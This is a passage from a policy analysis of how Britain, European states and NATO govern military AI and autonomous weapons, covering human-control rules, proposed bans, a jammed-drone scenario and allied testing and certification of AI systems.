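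The procedures differ more. The American directive sends such a drone to named senior officials because of the type of weapon it is, whereas in Britain the level of approval depends on the risk rating. British policy gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects" (physical attacks), but this does not appear to guarantee a decision by the most senior officials if the team rates the remaining risk as low. A well-controlled Harpy could conceivably be reviewed by less senior officials in Britain than in the United States.

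A program that recommends targets falls outside the American directive, although the Pentagon's general AI principles cover it. In Britain it needs a risk rating and detailed evidence, and a high rating could send it to a minister. The two countries are therefore more likely to reach different decisions about this kind of software than about a missile or a drone. British officers must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before using it, so American approval alone would not be enough.

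### The House of Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee examined this policy in *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023. The committee found context-appropriate control hard to define because the minimum level of human involvement depends on many factors, including the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the system operates. It wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. It also asked the government to show Parliament that its weapons reviews could deal with systems that keep learning after deployment.

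The committee's main complaint was that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It proposed a definition of full autonomy close to the American one, but limited it to lethal force and added target identification as a condition.

In its reply of February 2024, the UK Government refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons. It feared that campaigners and other states would use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, which hostile countries would ignore. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do and disregarded the controls on it, so a weapon might count as autonomous even if its users had blocked all its autonomous functions.

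The objection about blocked functions is reasonable, but it is an argument for better wording. The United States has had a definition since 2012 and has neither banned autonomous weapons nor accepted a treaty against them. Without a definition, Parliament cannot easily tell which British weapons the promise about full autonomy covers.

The government conceded more on other points, agreeing that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training, though not an engineer's knowledge of the system. It declined to commit to annual figures on AI spending because AI is usually one component of a larger programme, and it compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone.

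### Policy and practice in 2025 and 2026

JSP 936 was the government's main explanation of how it would apply its principles, but its cover note calls it an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. By October 2025 all 17 organisations involved, from the Royal Navy to the UK Ministry of Defence's police force, had nominated a senior officer for AI, but the ministry still described the work as being at a "formative stage". Every officer's statement mentioned a need for more qualified staff, and the ministry said it was still turning policy into guidance for particular uses.

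The same report maintains that the level of governance matches the amount of AI in use. This conclusion relies on the organisations' own statements, so it is weaker evidence than the shortages they admit to. Pulse Augur's summary of a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, also points to practical difficulties in applying JSP 936 and a need for better assurance methods.

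The government announced £1 billion for the digital targeting web in 2025 and, according to POST, plans a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a brief for companies, tells them to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed.

In one line of the brief, the ministry asks for people to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The ministry probably meant that AI, not people, should augment decision making, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate the AI's outputs and ensure that the outputs comply with the rules of engagement. The slip is unfortunate because companies will use the brief to design targeting software.

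People in British defence disagree about how much difference the digital targeting web will make. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards. According to the UK Defence Journal, one senior policymaker told RUSI's researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The researchers warned that pursuing a set number of targets in a set time could squeeze out human judgement.

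Britain also changed its prime minister and defence secretary in summer 2026, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The new government under Andy Burnham has made agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States. The Ukrainian agreement gives Britain battlefield data for training its systems. The 2022 standard appears to remain in force, and JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026.

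Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the armed forces introduce AI. JSP 936 already makes many tests mandatory, but the ministry can tailor the requirements when a project cannot meet them. The case for transparency is the stronger of the two, because the public has little way of knowing how often the ministry does this.

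### Canada and other allies

Canada's position is similar. Its 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, committed the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. In 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau went further, instructing the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. But in 2023 Canada joined Britain, the United States, Australia, Japan and others in proposing to the UN group draft articles that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law but would not require a person to approve every attack. Australia, which is not in NATO, comes closest to the British model. It has what it calls a "system of control", which runs from a weapon's design to the period after its use.

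## The European case for prohibiting weapons without human control

Several European governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that no person controls and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden set out this approach in their *Working paper* (2022) for the UN expert group. They proposed to outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". States could still develop and use other lethal weapons with autonomous functions as long as people kept appropriate control over them.

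Unlike American policy, the two-tier approach would create a class of weapons that no official, however senior, could approve.

Supporters of a ban argue that humanitarian law requires people to make certain judgments about an attack. People cannot make these judgments about a weapon outside their control, so nobody can use such a weapon lawfully. Supporters add that using one would be wrong even if the law allowed it. They think states should regulate other autonomous weapons rather than ban them, because these weapons can be useful and people can control them in advance.

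### Why some weapons should be off limits

The best argument for the legal claim is that commanders cannot judge an attack they could not foresee. The seven governments therefore want commanders and operators to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. France's Defence Ethics Committee, in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), gives the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. The right decision depends on the context and the rules of engagement, so soldiers do not always decide the same way, and programmers would struggle to write a rule for it.

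In *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, the German law professor Dederer (2018) reports a prevailing legal view that autonomous weapons will generally not be unlawful in themselves, so the main question is how armed forces use them. Some experts see compliance with humanitarian law as a largely technical problem that engineers could in principle solve.

Supporters of a ban can reply that better sensors would not give a human control of the weapon. But a commander who launches a well-understood weapon into a well-understood area has also made a judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. The legal argument is therefore strong against weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee, and much weaker against predictable ones that act alone. The seven governments describe weapons that cannot comply with the law as already "de facto prohibited". A new ban would mainly turn a conclusion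 each state draws for itself into a shared rule.

In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026), a report to the French National Assembly, the legislator Pierre Pribetich shares the ICRC's moral objection to handing life-and-death decisions to machines. He also fears that responsibility would be split among programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians until nobody clearly had it. The ethics committee is more concerned with what such weapons would do to the French forces. It believes that they would break the chain of command and violate soldiers' commitments to honour and the controlled use of force, and that handing the decision to fire to a machine might cause an "identity crisis" in the ranks.

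Mines and traps have long killed people without anyone deciding to kill at that moment, as Pribetich acknowledges, so the absence of a human decision at the end cannot be the whole problem. Pribetich thinks the problem is a combination of features: a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person assessing the situation at the relevant time, it behaves unpredictably because it reacts to its surroundings, and nobody can trace the decision afterwards. This is more convincing, but each feature is a matter of degree, and a ban needs a clear threshold. The comparison with mines also supports the case for prohibition, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

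### Why regulate the rest

A ban on all autonomy in weapons would outlaw a ship's anti-missile gun along with the weapons that worry people most. The ethics committee lists several benefits of limited autonomy, including faster operations, more precise strikes and less danger to soldiers. In its submission to the UN secretary-general, France (2024) says that autonomy will enter weapons gradually and that states should not unduly hamper responsible development.

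France attached to that submission a more detailed proposal it had drafted with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. States would have to test permitted weapons, review their legality and train their operators. They would also have to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. In France's view, control is sufficient only if people make informed decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the potential target, the weapon and the circumstances to keep the attack lawful.

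Pribetich accepts the aim but calls the French dividing line too formal and easy to get around. If states agreed on a threshold, they could build weapons that stayed just below it and raise the level of autonomy quickly in wartime. Pribetich compares this to countries that stay just short of having nuclear weapons, but admits the analogy is imperfect. The comparison probably understates the problem, because a drone might need only a software update to cross the line.

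The ethics committee anticipated part of this objection, as it wants the distinction to depend on technical safeguards and certification as well as on proper use. Such safeguards could stop a careless operator, but a government could remove them from its own weapons. France's outline for an agreement includes consultation between states and a voluntary exchange of good practice, but no inspections.

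Proponents also disagree about how much the ban should cover. *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023), a paper for a German political foundation, proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that do not allow *sufficient* human control. That is broader than the governments' phrase "completely outside human control". Minor's ban would cover a weapon under slight but inadequate control, whereas the governments could argue that such a weapon should be regulated and improved instead.

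### France: full and partial autonomy

The French government renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons before the ethics committee gave its opinion. In April 2019 the armed forces minister promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The committee's main contribution was to define what the government had renounced. France (2021) told the UN group that its proposals built on the committee's opinion.

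Under the committee's definition, a fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own rules of operation, especially its rules for attacking targets, and go beyond the framework its commanders set. It can also act without human commanders assessing the situation. With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders assess the situation first and can then let the weapon identify, classify, intercept and attack targets within limits of time and space.

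A partially autonomous weapon in the French sense can therefore be autonomous in the American sense. It may select and attack a target that no person has seen, provided that the target fits the mission. French politicians sometimes describe the policy as stricter. Pribetich writes that the final decision to attack remains with a human, and Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing legislator, told colleagues that French doctrine guarantees a human in the loop, but the committee's definition guarantees neither. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 defined lethal autonomous weapons more simply, as weapons that choose and engage targets by themselves in a changing environment. That definition would cover many of the weapons the committee accepts.

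The committee requires commanders to define the objective, area, time limit and rules of engagement for every mission that uses those weapons. Under its rules, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. One weapon may not give another a task outside the original framework unless commanders approve it first. In an emergency, commanders must explicitly approve any new framework.

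But the committee concedes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the limits would bring a military advantage and be acceptable to commanders. It doesn't explain what would make a case exceptional. It also notes that some experts consider a weapon that changes its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person must have programmed it to do so. This objection matters in practice because, if engineers write a rule that lets a drone widen its search when it finds nothing, a lawyer could say either that the drone has changed its mission or that it has followed its original one.

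The 2021 opinion excludes software that only recommends targets, because the committee saw no benefit in studying it together with weapons. FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, argues for widening the debate to the roles of people and technology in the whole chain of decisions. The ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) has since issued a separate opinion on military AI with nine principles and twelve recommendations.

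### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany has used similar language for years. The Berlin research institute SWP (2021) noted that Germany sought an international *Ächtung* of autonomous weapons beyond human control. SWP pointed out that the word, which can mean anything from moral condemnation to a legal ban, need not imply anything legally binding. Later that year, the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats made the same demand in their coalition agreement, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and FDP, 2021).

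The next coalition, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, did not repeat this pledge in the foreign and defence policy section of its agreement, the SPD's *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025). It promised to bring more AI and uncrewed systems into the armed forces, including systems able to fight, and to recognise partner countries' certifications where possible instead of repeating them. This should speed up purchases, but Germany might then rely on weapon tests by an ally with a looser idea of human control.

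The policy survived the change of government. The Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a written answer to questions from the far-right opposition party AfD, distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The federal government rejects the last kind and seeks an international ban on it, this time using the unambiguous word *Verbot*. It also wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

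Other answers were less informative. The AfD asked whether defences would become less effective if drone swarms grew too large for people to control. The government said there was no such danger, because the armed forces always use AI in line with the law and the rules of engagement. It did not say whether soldiers could do so against a swarm. Asked who would be responsible if a software error led to an attack on civilians, the government said only that lawyers would have to assess each case.

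Germany's parliament must approve each armed deployment, a check that many allies lack, and its mandate sets the framework for the operation. Parliament could in principle use a mandate to restrict autonomous weapons, but a mandate covers a whole mission and is unlikely to specify how long a particular drone may search for targets.

The Netherlands signed the 2022 paper but was not among the seven sponsors of the more detailed 2024 proposal. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), the Dutch are among the Europeans who emphasise the context of an operation and existing law more than rigid definitions. This emphasis is compatible with the 2022 paper, which lets limits on time and area vary with the situation.

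A 2017 Dutch paper for the UN group defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The Dutch government held that people could still exercise meaningful control over such a weapon in the "wider loop", which includes the planning before launch. This heavy reliance on prior control is probably closer to British policy than the German wording is.

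### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose French, German and Dutch units each launch the same type of loitering munition. Each operator has ordered the munition to spend 20 minutes searching a square five kilometres across for air-defence vehicles. After five minutes, enemy jamming cuts the link between operator and munition.

If the operator has already chosen a particular vehicle and the drone only completes its dive, none of the three countries' policies would seem to forbid the attack. The drone is then doing roughly what many guided missiles do.

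The case is harder if the drone finds a vehicle by itself after losing its link. The French committee's definition still seems to permit an attack, because the commander set the limits and the drone has stayed inside them. But the committee also wants commanders to be able to cancel a mission, and nobody can do that without the link. An ambulance might have parked beside the vehicle since the launch, and the commander would not know. The drone's software would have to recognise the ambulance, or the original limits would have to be tight enough that one was unlikely to arrive.

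The 2022 paper, which all three countries signed, calls for communication links and for the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". A government could argue that jamming makes this infeasible. Another could reply that the exception covers only weapons that cannot have such a link, and that engineers could have programmed this one to abort. The text does not settle this. Given its 2017 definition, the Netherlands might be the most willing to let the drone continue. Germany would have to decide whether a drone nobody can reach is still under human control.

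If the drone leaves the square or starts attacking supply trucks, it has changed its mission without human approval. The 2024 proposal by France, Germany and others would prohibit a weapon capable of this. Germany and the Netherlands should reach the same result under the 2022 paper, which requires a person to approve any substantial change to a mission. But if the operator's original orders had allowed the drone to extend its search after 15 minutes, all three governments could plausibly say it was still following them. Much of the protection therefore depends on how narrowly people define the mission, and the ban doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be.

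The same ambiguity appears in French politics. In an Assemblée nationale amendment, the Green group argued that some loitering munitions can already operate fully autonomously, and sought to ensure that France would not acquire such weapons. The ethics committee noted parliament's 2020 finding that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The Greens applied the term to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while the committee reserved it for those that can rewrite their own mission.

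### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act would not decide any of these cases. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, explains that the act's exclusion of military AI depends on a system's purpose. A program that recognises vehicles in drone images falls outside the act if only armed forces use it, but the act may apply to its use by border guards. Humanitarian law, export controls and procurement law still apply to military systems, but they lack the act's detailed duties for high-risk AI.

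The 2021 regulation for the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, excludes projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. It exempts early-warning systems and countermeasures with a defensive purpose. The fund could therefore support work on detecting and stopping an enemy's autonomous drones, but not on developing the same drones for attacks on people.

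The condition is narrower than it sounds. The word "possibility" suggests that a drone could qualify if it had a mode in which an operator approves each target, even if another mode needed no operator. "Strikes against humans" is also ambiguous. An uncrewed radar is clearly not a human target, but a tank usually has a crew, and the clause leaves unclear whether an attack on the tank counts as a strike against the people inside. The jammed drone might be eligible for either reason.

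The condition does not cover purchases from national budgets, but the fund is large enough to influence companies. It awarded close to €1 billion to 62 projects from its 2024 budget and announced another €1.07 billion for 57 projects in April 2026, according to CMS. One project is developing an AI-driven swarm of ten drones. However, the fund is a small share of European defence spending, and a company that disliked the condition could look for a national customer instead.

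As Pribetich recounts, the European Parliament called in 2018 for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and it repeated its support for international rules in 2021.

### Pressure from the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the case for military autonomy more urgent. German governments had argued for almost two decades about whether to arm drones. By early 2026 Germany was buying loitering munitions, and the federal government told the AfD that AI-supported weapons were necessary for the country's defence. It also called a credible NATO deterrent essential, including one with AI-supported loitering munitions. German risk assessments for military AI now cover the danger of not using it as well as the danger of using it.

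The German company Helsing advertised its HX-2 attack drone in 2024 as able to search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data link. It also said a human would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Both statements can be true if the operator chooses the target before the link fails, but they are hard to reconcile if the drone chooses it afterwards. A buyer would need to know which the software permits, and the sales description does not make this clear.

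Countries near Russia do not all reject a ban, although proximity to Russia may make governments more cautious about giving up weapons. The Lieber Institute lists various Nordic, Baltic, Central and Eastern European allies, along with the Netherlands, among those that prefer flexible standards. Poland co-sponsored the more flexible 2023 draft articles with Britain, Canada and the United States. But Finland and Norway, which both border Russia, signed the 2022 paper, and Bulgaria and Norway co-sponsored the 2024 proposal.

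The front-line states have been clearer about anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty banning them, arguing that Russia was not bound by it and that they might need mines to defend their territory. They could apply the same reasoning to drones. Jammers are cheap, and a drone that must abort whenever it loses its link is easy to defeat. If Russian drones kept attacking after losing their links, a European brigade might lose soldiers and ground because of a rule that only it obeyed. FMES asks more generally how democracies can follow their ethics without naively giving rivals a potentially decisive lead.

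Supporters of the two-tier approach can reply that the ban would reduce military capability very little. A brigade commander has no obvious use for a weapon that sets its own mission, and the approach would still permit anti-missile guns, guided drones and perhaps even the jammed drone, if it kept to its limits. The ethics committee also recommends research into ways of neutralising an enemy's fully autonomous weapons without using such weapons in response. This is a good answer to the charge of unilateral disarmament, but it also creates a difficulty for supporters, because a ban that restricts armies so little may not give civilians much more protection.

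Stricter conditions on permitted weapons raise more serious military objections. A rule that every drone must keep a working link to its operator would protect people better than a ban on machines that rewrite their orders, but it would sacrifice far more military capability on a jammed battlefield. Front-line governments have a reasonable case for an exception when planners can keep the area small and free of civilians. The case is much weaker near a town, where losing the link also removes the best chance of calling off a mistaken attack.

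Supporters also argue that insecurity makes common rules more valuable. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, holds that international norms are more important than ever in the current climate and that a treaty could reduce some of the risks. Pribetich cites the treaties on chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions to argue that an agreement can change the behaviour of armies and manufacturers even in countries that do not join. Pribetich adds that clear rules would reduce the fear that drives each side to build more autonomous weapons. The departures from the mine treaty weaken this argument but do not refute it. They show that states may abandon a ban when they feel threatened, but most parties have stayed, and the treaty had already led many countries to destroy their stockpiles.

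Non-state groups also complicate the case for prohibition. Pierre Fossier, scientific director of the French defence company Thales, told Pribetich that rudimentary autonomous weapons take only limited resources to build. A treaty would not stop a terrorist group from building one, but it could make states more careful about exporting the components and software. Export controls could cover only some of these, because many also have civilian uses.

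## NATO's common principles and how compliance is checked

NATO's members disagree about banning autonomous weapons, but they have all accepted six common principles for military AI. Allied defence ministers endorsed these Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO describes the principles as a baseline for its members and applies them to all types of AI, which would include office software as well as weapons. The principles do not change existing national and international obligations, so each country's own policy on human control still applies.

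### What the principles demand

Suppose a company is developing a program that recognises armoured vehicles in drone pictures, and an army wants to use it to find targets. Each principle asks something of the developer, the commander or both:

- Lawfulness: the army must develop and use the program in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and, where it applies, human rights law. A commander can't attack a protected vehicle just because the program labelled it a tank.
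- Responsibility and accountability: people must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and there must be clear human responsibility. If the program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the army should be able to establish who answers for the attack.
- Explainability and traceability: the program must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The developer would need to record its data sources and methods, so that reviewers could investigate the mistake.
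- Reliability: the program must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the army must test it for those uses throughout its life. If the tests covered only open fields in daylight, a commander should not rely on it in a city at night.
- Governability: people must be able to interact with the program appropriately, and it must be possible to disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: the developer must take active steps to minimise unintended bias in the program and its data. The strategy mentions gender and ethnicity, which matter most for software that identifies people. A vehicle program might have a similar problem if its training pictures included few of the lorries that local farmers drive.

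Five of NATO's six principles closely resemble the Pentagon's older ethics principles for AI, and NATO added the sixth, lawfulness. Three of the six depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". As with the American standard for weapons, allies disagree mostly about what that word requires.

### Governability has no authorisation threshold

Of NATO's principles, governability is the most closely related to the dispute over human control. It requires an AI system to work as intended, allow appropriate interaction with people, let them detect and prevent unintended effects, and have an off switch.

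None of this sets an authorisation threshold, the point at which a country's rules require a person to approve an action before a system takes it. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for every target can satisfy the principle, and so can one that attacks by itself while an operator watches, ready to switch it off. The automatic ship defences that Britain considers acceptable would probably also qualify, as long as the crew could shut them down.

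An off switch also offers limited protection, because somebody must first notice that something is wrong, and a program that puts a civilian lorry at the top of a target list shows no sign of a fault. The operator then needs enough time and a working connection to deactivate the system. The principle doesn't require a person to do this, so a government could argue that a loitering munition complies if it aborts by itself after losing its radio link. If a commander deliberately gave the munition too large an area to search, its behaviour would be intended, and this part of the principle would not apply.

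A one-sentence principle cannot reasonably set a threshold for everything from translation software to missile defence, so weapons need a more specific rule, which NATO has not published. Its scientists have studied in more detail how to design and measure human control. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised allied machines but not the authority under which they act, a gap that matters most when allies share one targeting system.

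The Autonomy Implementation Plan, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, would have been an obvious place for such a rule. In the published summary, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and undertakes to follow the guiding principles that states agreed at the UN weapons talks in 2019. The plan calls for allies to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy" when they combine their systems, but the summary doesn't explain who would have to approve what. It also lists a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are as something still to achieve. Sixteen months later, Britain refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons.

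### What changed in 2024

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024. The official summary contains few details, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted. The summary repeats the six principles unchanged and does not mention autonomous weapons.

The revision's most visible addition is generative AI. NATO now considers it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The revision distinguishes between narrow AI, designed for a specific task, and models that can perform many complex tasks. The latter are difficult to reconcile with the reliability principle, which requires well-defined uses. The same language model might summarise intelligence reports and suggest targets, and testing it for the first use would reveal little about its reliability in the second. The summary does not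 explain how to apply the principle to such a model.

The revision also pays more attention to how allies would check compliance. It calls for more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI. Test centres should be able to determine whether an application is safe to use and complies with the principles. NATO also wants "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through its defence planning process, which sets targets for the capabilities each member should provide. These are goals, and the summary sets no deadlines for them.

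### The review board

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose creation ministers endorsed in October 2022, is responsible for turning the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who can come from government, universities, companies or civil society. NATO wants the board to build trust, translate the principles into usable standards and tools, and give allies a forum to exchange experience. The board must also ensure that its work does not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

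Under the board's mandate, the people who lead AI projects in NATO's own organisation periodically assess whether their projects follow the principles. The organisation must also comply with the board's certification standard "once issued". The mandate does not provide for outside inspections or explicitly give the board power to stop a project.

Self-assessment has some value, because a project leader who must write down what a program is for may discover that nobody has decided. But as with the British risk ratings, the people filling in the form are the ones most likely to overlook a problem. NATO also does not appear to have published any completed assessments that outsiders could check.

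The rules are looser still for member countries, which "may choose" to use the board's tools. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which allied leaders endorsed in The Hague, acknowledges that members develop almost all military capabilities themselves. Few governments would agree to a compulsory audit, because it would let officials from 31 other countries examine their weapons, including the faults an enemy would most like to know about.

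The board's firmest requirements therefore apply to the least controversial systems. In early 2023 NATO was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis, according to NATO (2023). Image analysis might well contribute to targeting, so not all of these projects are harmless. But a member's attack drone, which can kill people directly, does not have to go through the board.

### The missing certification standard

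The board's most concrete promise was a certification standard for responsible AI, which it began working on at its first meeting on 7 February 2023 and which was due by the end of that year. NATO wanted the standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability, and to help companies as well as public institutions.

The planned standard would have covered the development process. It could have certified that a team had recorded its data sources, defined the program's use and run the right kinds of test, but not that the program would recognise a tank in fog. Even so, it would have given allies a common list of the evidence a developer should produce.

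There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation by a NATO official (Nguyen, 2024), lists the alliance's technology milestones up to May 2024, but not the standard. Two months later, the revised strategy still described standards as something to develop. *Innovation and technology* (2026), a NATO web page updated on 30 November 2026, has a timeline that records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The timeline includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal, so it would probably include a finished standard. NATO may have completed a version for internal use, but companies and the public cannot consult it.

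The Pentagon worked with NATO on a NATO version of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist that takes officials through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, described this work in autumn 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The two sides matched the checklist to NATO's principles, but NATO's version is not public. The American original is a "self-evaluation resource", according to Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, so NATO's version probably relies on self-assessment too.

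NATO also approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework in August 2025 (NATO, 2025). Reliable AI requires good data, but a data framework can't replace a standard for the AI systems that use the data.

The clearest practical use of the principles is in finance. The NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund backed by 24 allies, invests in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Under its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), the fund assesses a company, its business strategy and its technology against the principles before investing, then reviews responsible use every year and agrees an action plan with the company. A start-up that needs money has a good reason to cooperate. But the fund invests in a limited number of young companies and has no say over what an established manufacturer sells to a defence ministry.

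### Why one ally's tests may not satisfy another

Without a common standard, each ally tests AI in its own way. The principles allow this because they accept certification by NATO, a national authority or both. If Spain had tested a program that recognises armoured vehicles and Norway wanted to use it near its northern border, Norwegian officials could still have good reasons not to rely on the test results, even if they trusted their Spanish colleagues completely.

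The most obvious problem is that Spain and Norway look different from the air. Suppose the program wrongly marked one in 200 civilian vehicles as armoured during tests on dry Spanish farmland. In deep snow and winter darkness, it might get one in 20 wrong. If Norwegian drones photographed 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, there would be 100 false alarms a day instead of the 10 expected from the Spanish tests. The Spanish results would still be accurate for the conditions tested, but they wouldn't show how well the program works in a Norwegian winter.

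The number of mistakes that get through also depends on the people who check the program's results. Spanish analysts may have had two minutes to check each result, whereas a Norwegian unit under attack might have 20 seconds. The program's error rate alone therefore doesn't show how many mistakes get through, which requires measuring the error rate of the program and the people checking it together.

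Norway could try to settle these doubts by examining the Spanish test data, but much of it may be secret. The pictures could show how well Spain's sensors work or where its drones fly. A list of the program's failures would be even more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to hide tanks from the program. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from an EU body that supports cooperation between defence ministries, recognises that the military need for secrecy often conflicts with the need for transparency. It recommends protocols to balance the two but leaves open how to reconcile them. The developer may also have commercial secrets to protect.

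Classification rules can block an exchange that both governments want. If some of the Spanish pictures came from an American satellite, Spain might need American permission to pass them on. Norwegian testers would need the right security clearances and a computer network approved for the material. Norway might receive only a certificate and an overall score, without the evidence behind them.

Even complete evidence goes out of date when a model changes, and the European Defence Agency expects that some military models will need frequent updates to cope with new data or security problems. If Norway approves the third version of the program and Spain then retrains it on pictures of newly camouflaged Russian vehicles, the fourth version may recognise tanks better but tractors worse. Armed forces will want the update quickly because the enemy has changed its camouflage, so they may be tempted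 to skip the new tests.

Two allies' programs can both pass their national tests and still cause problems when connected. Finabel's *One more challenge to EU unity?* explains that military decision-support systems often use fixed rules that people can understand. Existing frameworks for cooperation ensure that allied systems can connect and exchange data, but they don't cover whether the systems decide in similar ways. A Spanish program might rank targets by their distance from friendly troops and a Norwegian one by the type of vehicle. Given the same data, they could recommend different attacks without either malfunctioning.

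### What mutual acceptance would require

The Pentagon hoped that common tools would lead to reciprocity. Johnson thought that if two countries aligned their processes, one might not have to repeat the other's certification. The *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* has a similar aim and calls for allies to speed up the mutual recognition of certification standards on a voluntary basis. Allies should generally finish testing and integrating a new product within 12 months of identifying it, and complete the whole process from need to integration within 24 months. Those targets will be hard to meet if several armies repeat the same tests one after another.

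For Norway to accept the Spanish program, both countries would first have to describe its use in the same terms, including the terrain, weather, cameras and types of vehicle. Norway could then see which of its own conditions the Spanish tests had covered. It would also need error rates for each condition instead of one overall score, and an account of what the human analysts did and how long they had.

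Allies can run a useful check even when the program and the test data are secret. Norway could give its winter pictures to a trusted laboratory, and Spain could send the program there. The laboratory would report the results without showing Norway how the program worked or giving Spain the pictures. NATO already has much of the infrastructure for such tests. By March 2024 its innovation accelerator, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries, and in March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first campaign to test uncrewed systems. Allies still lack an agreement on which tests a program must pass and how well it must perform.

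The two countries would also need a rule for updates. The developer could give every version a digital fingerprint, so that Norwegian soldiers could confirm they were using the one the laboratory had tested. Minor changes might need only a short repeat test, while new training data or a new type of target would require a fuller one. Spain and Norway would have to warn each other about serious failures in service, or Norway might keep using a program that Spain had already withdrawn.

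Norway would still have to make some decisions itself, however good the Spanish evidence was. Its lawyers would decide whether Norwegian forces could lawfully use any weapon that relied on the program, and its commanders would decide when a person must approve an attack. Mutual acceptance can therefore save Norway from repeating much of the technical testing, but Norway must still determine how much human control is enough.

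NATO plans to award new "Innovation Badges" to products that have done well in its test centres, exercises or trials, so that other members can find technology already tested and vetted for security. A badge shows how mature and ready a product is. Nothing in the plan suggests that it also certifies the product's legality or the quality of human control, but a hurried buyer could easily assume that it does.

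Allies would also have to implement any common standard they agreed. In October 2024 defence ministers agreed to produce NATO standards faster and to improve allies' rate of implementing them, according to Agence Europe's *Defence ministers agree new initiative on normalisation*. The second commitment suggests that members do not always follow the standards they have agreed.

Allies could start with less controversial uses. In *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, Kliman (2026) observes that the United States and its allies still have no foundational standard for military AI, and suggests agreeing first on applications further removed from attacks, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data. This is sensible for logistics but less simple for surveillance, because the program that recognises armoured vehicles also processes surveillance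 data, and its mistakes can lead directly to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

### The EU's parallel work

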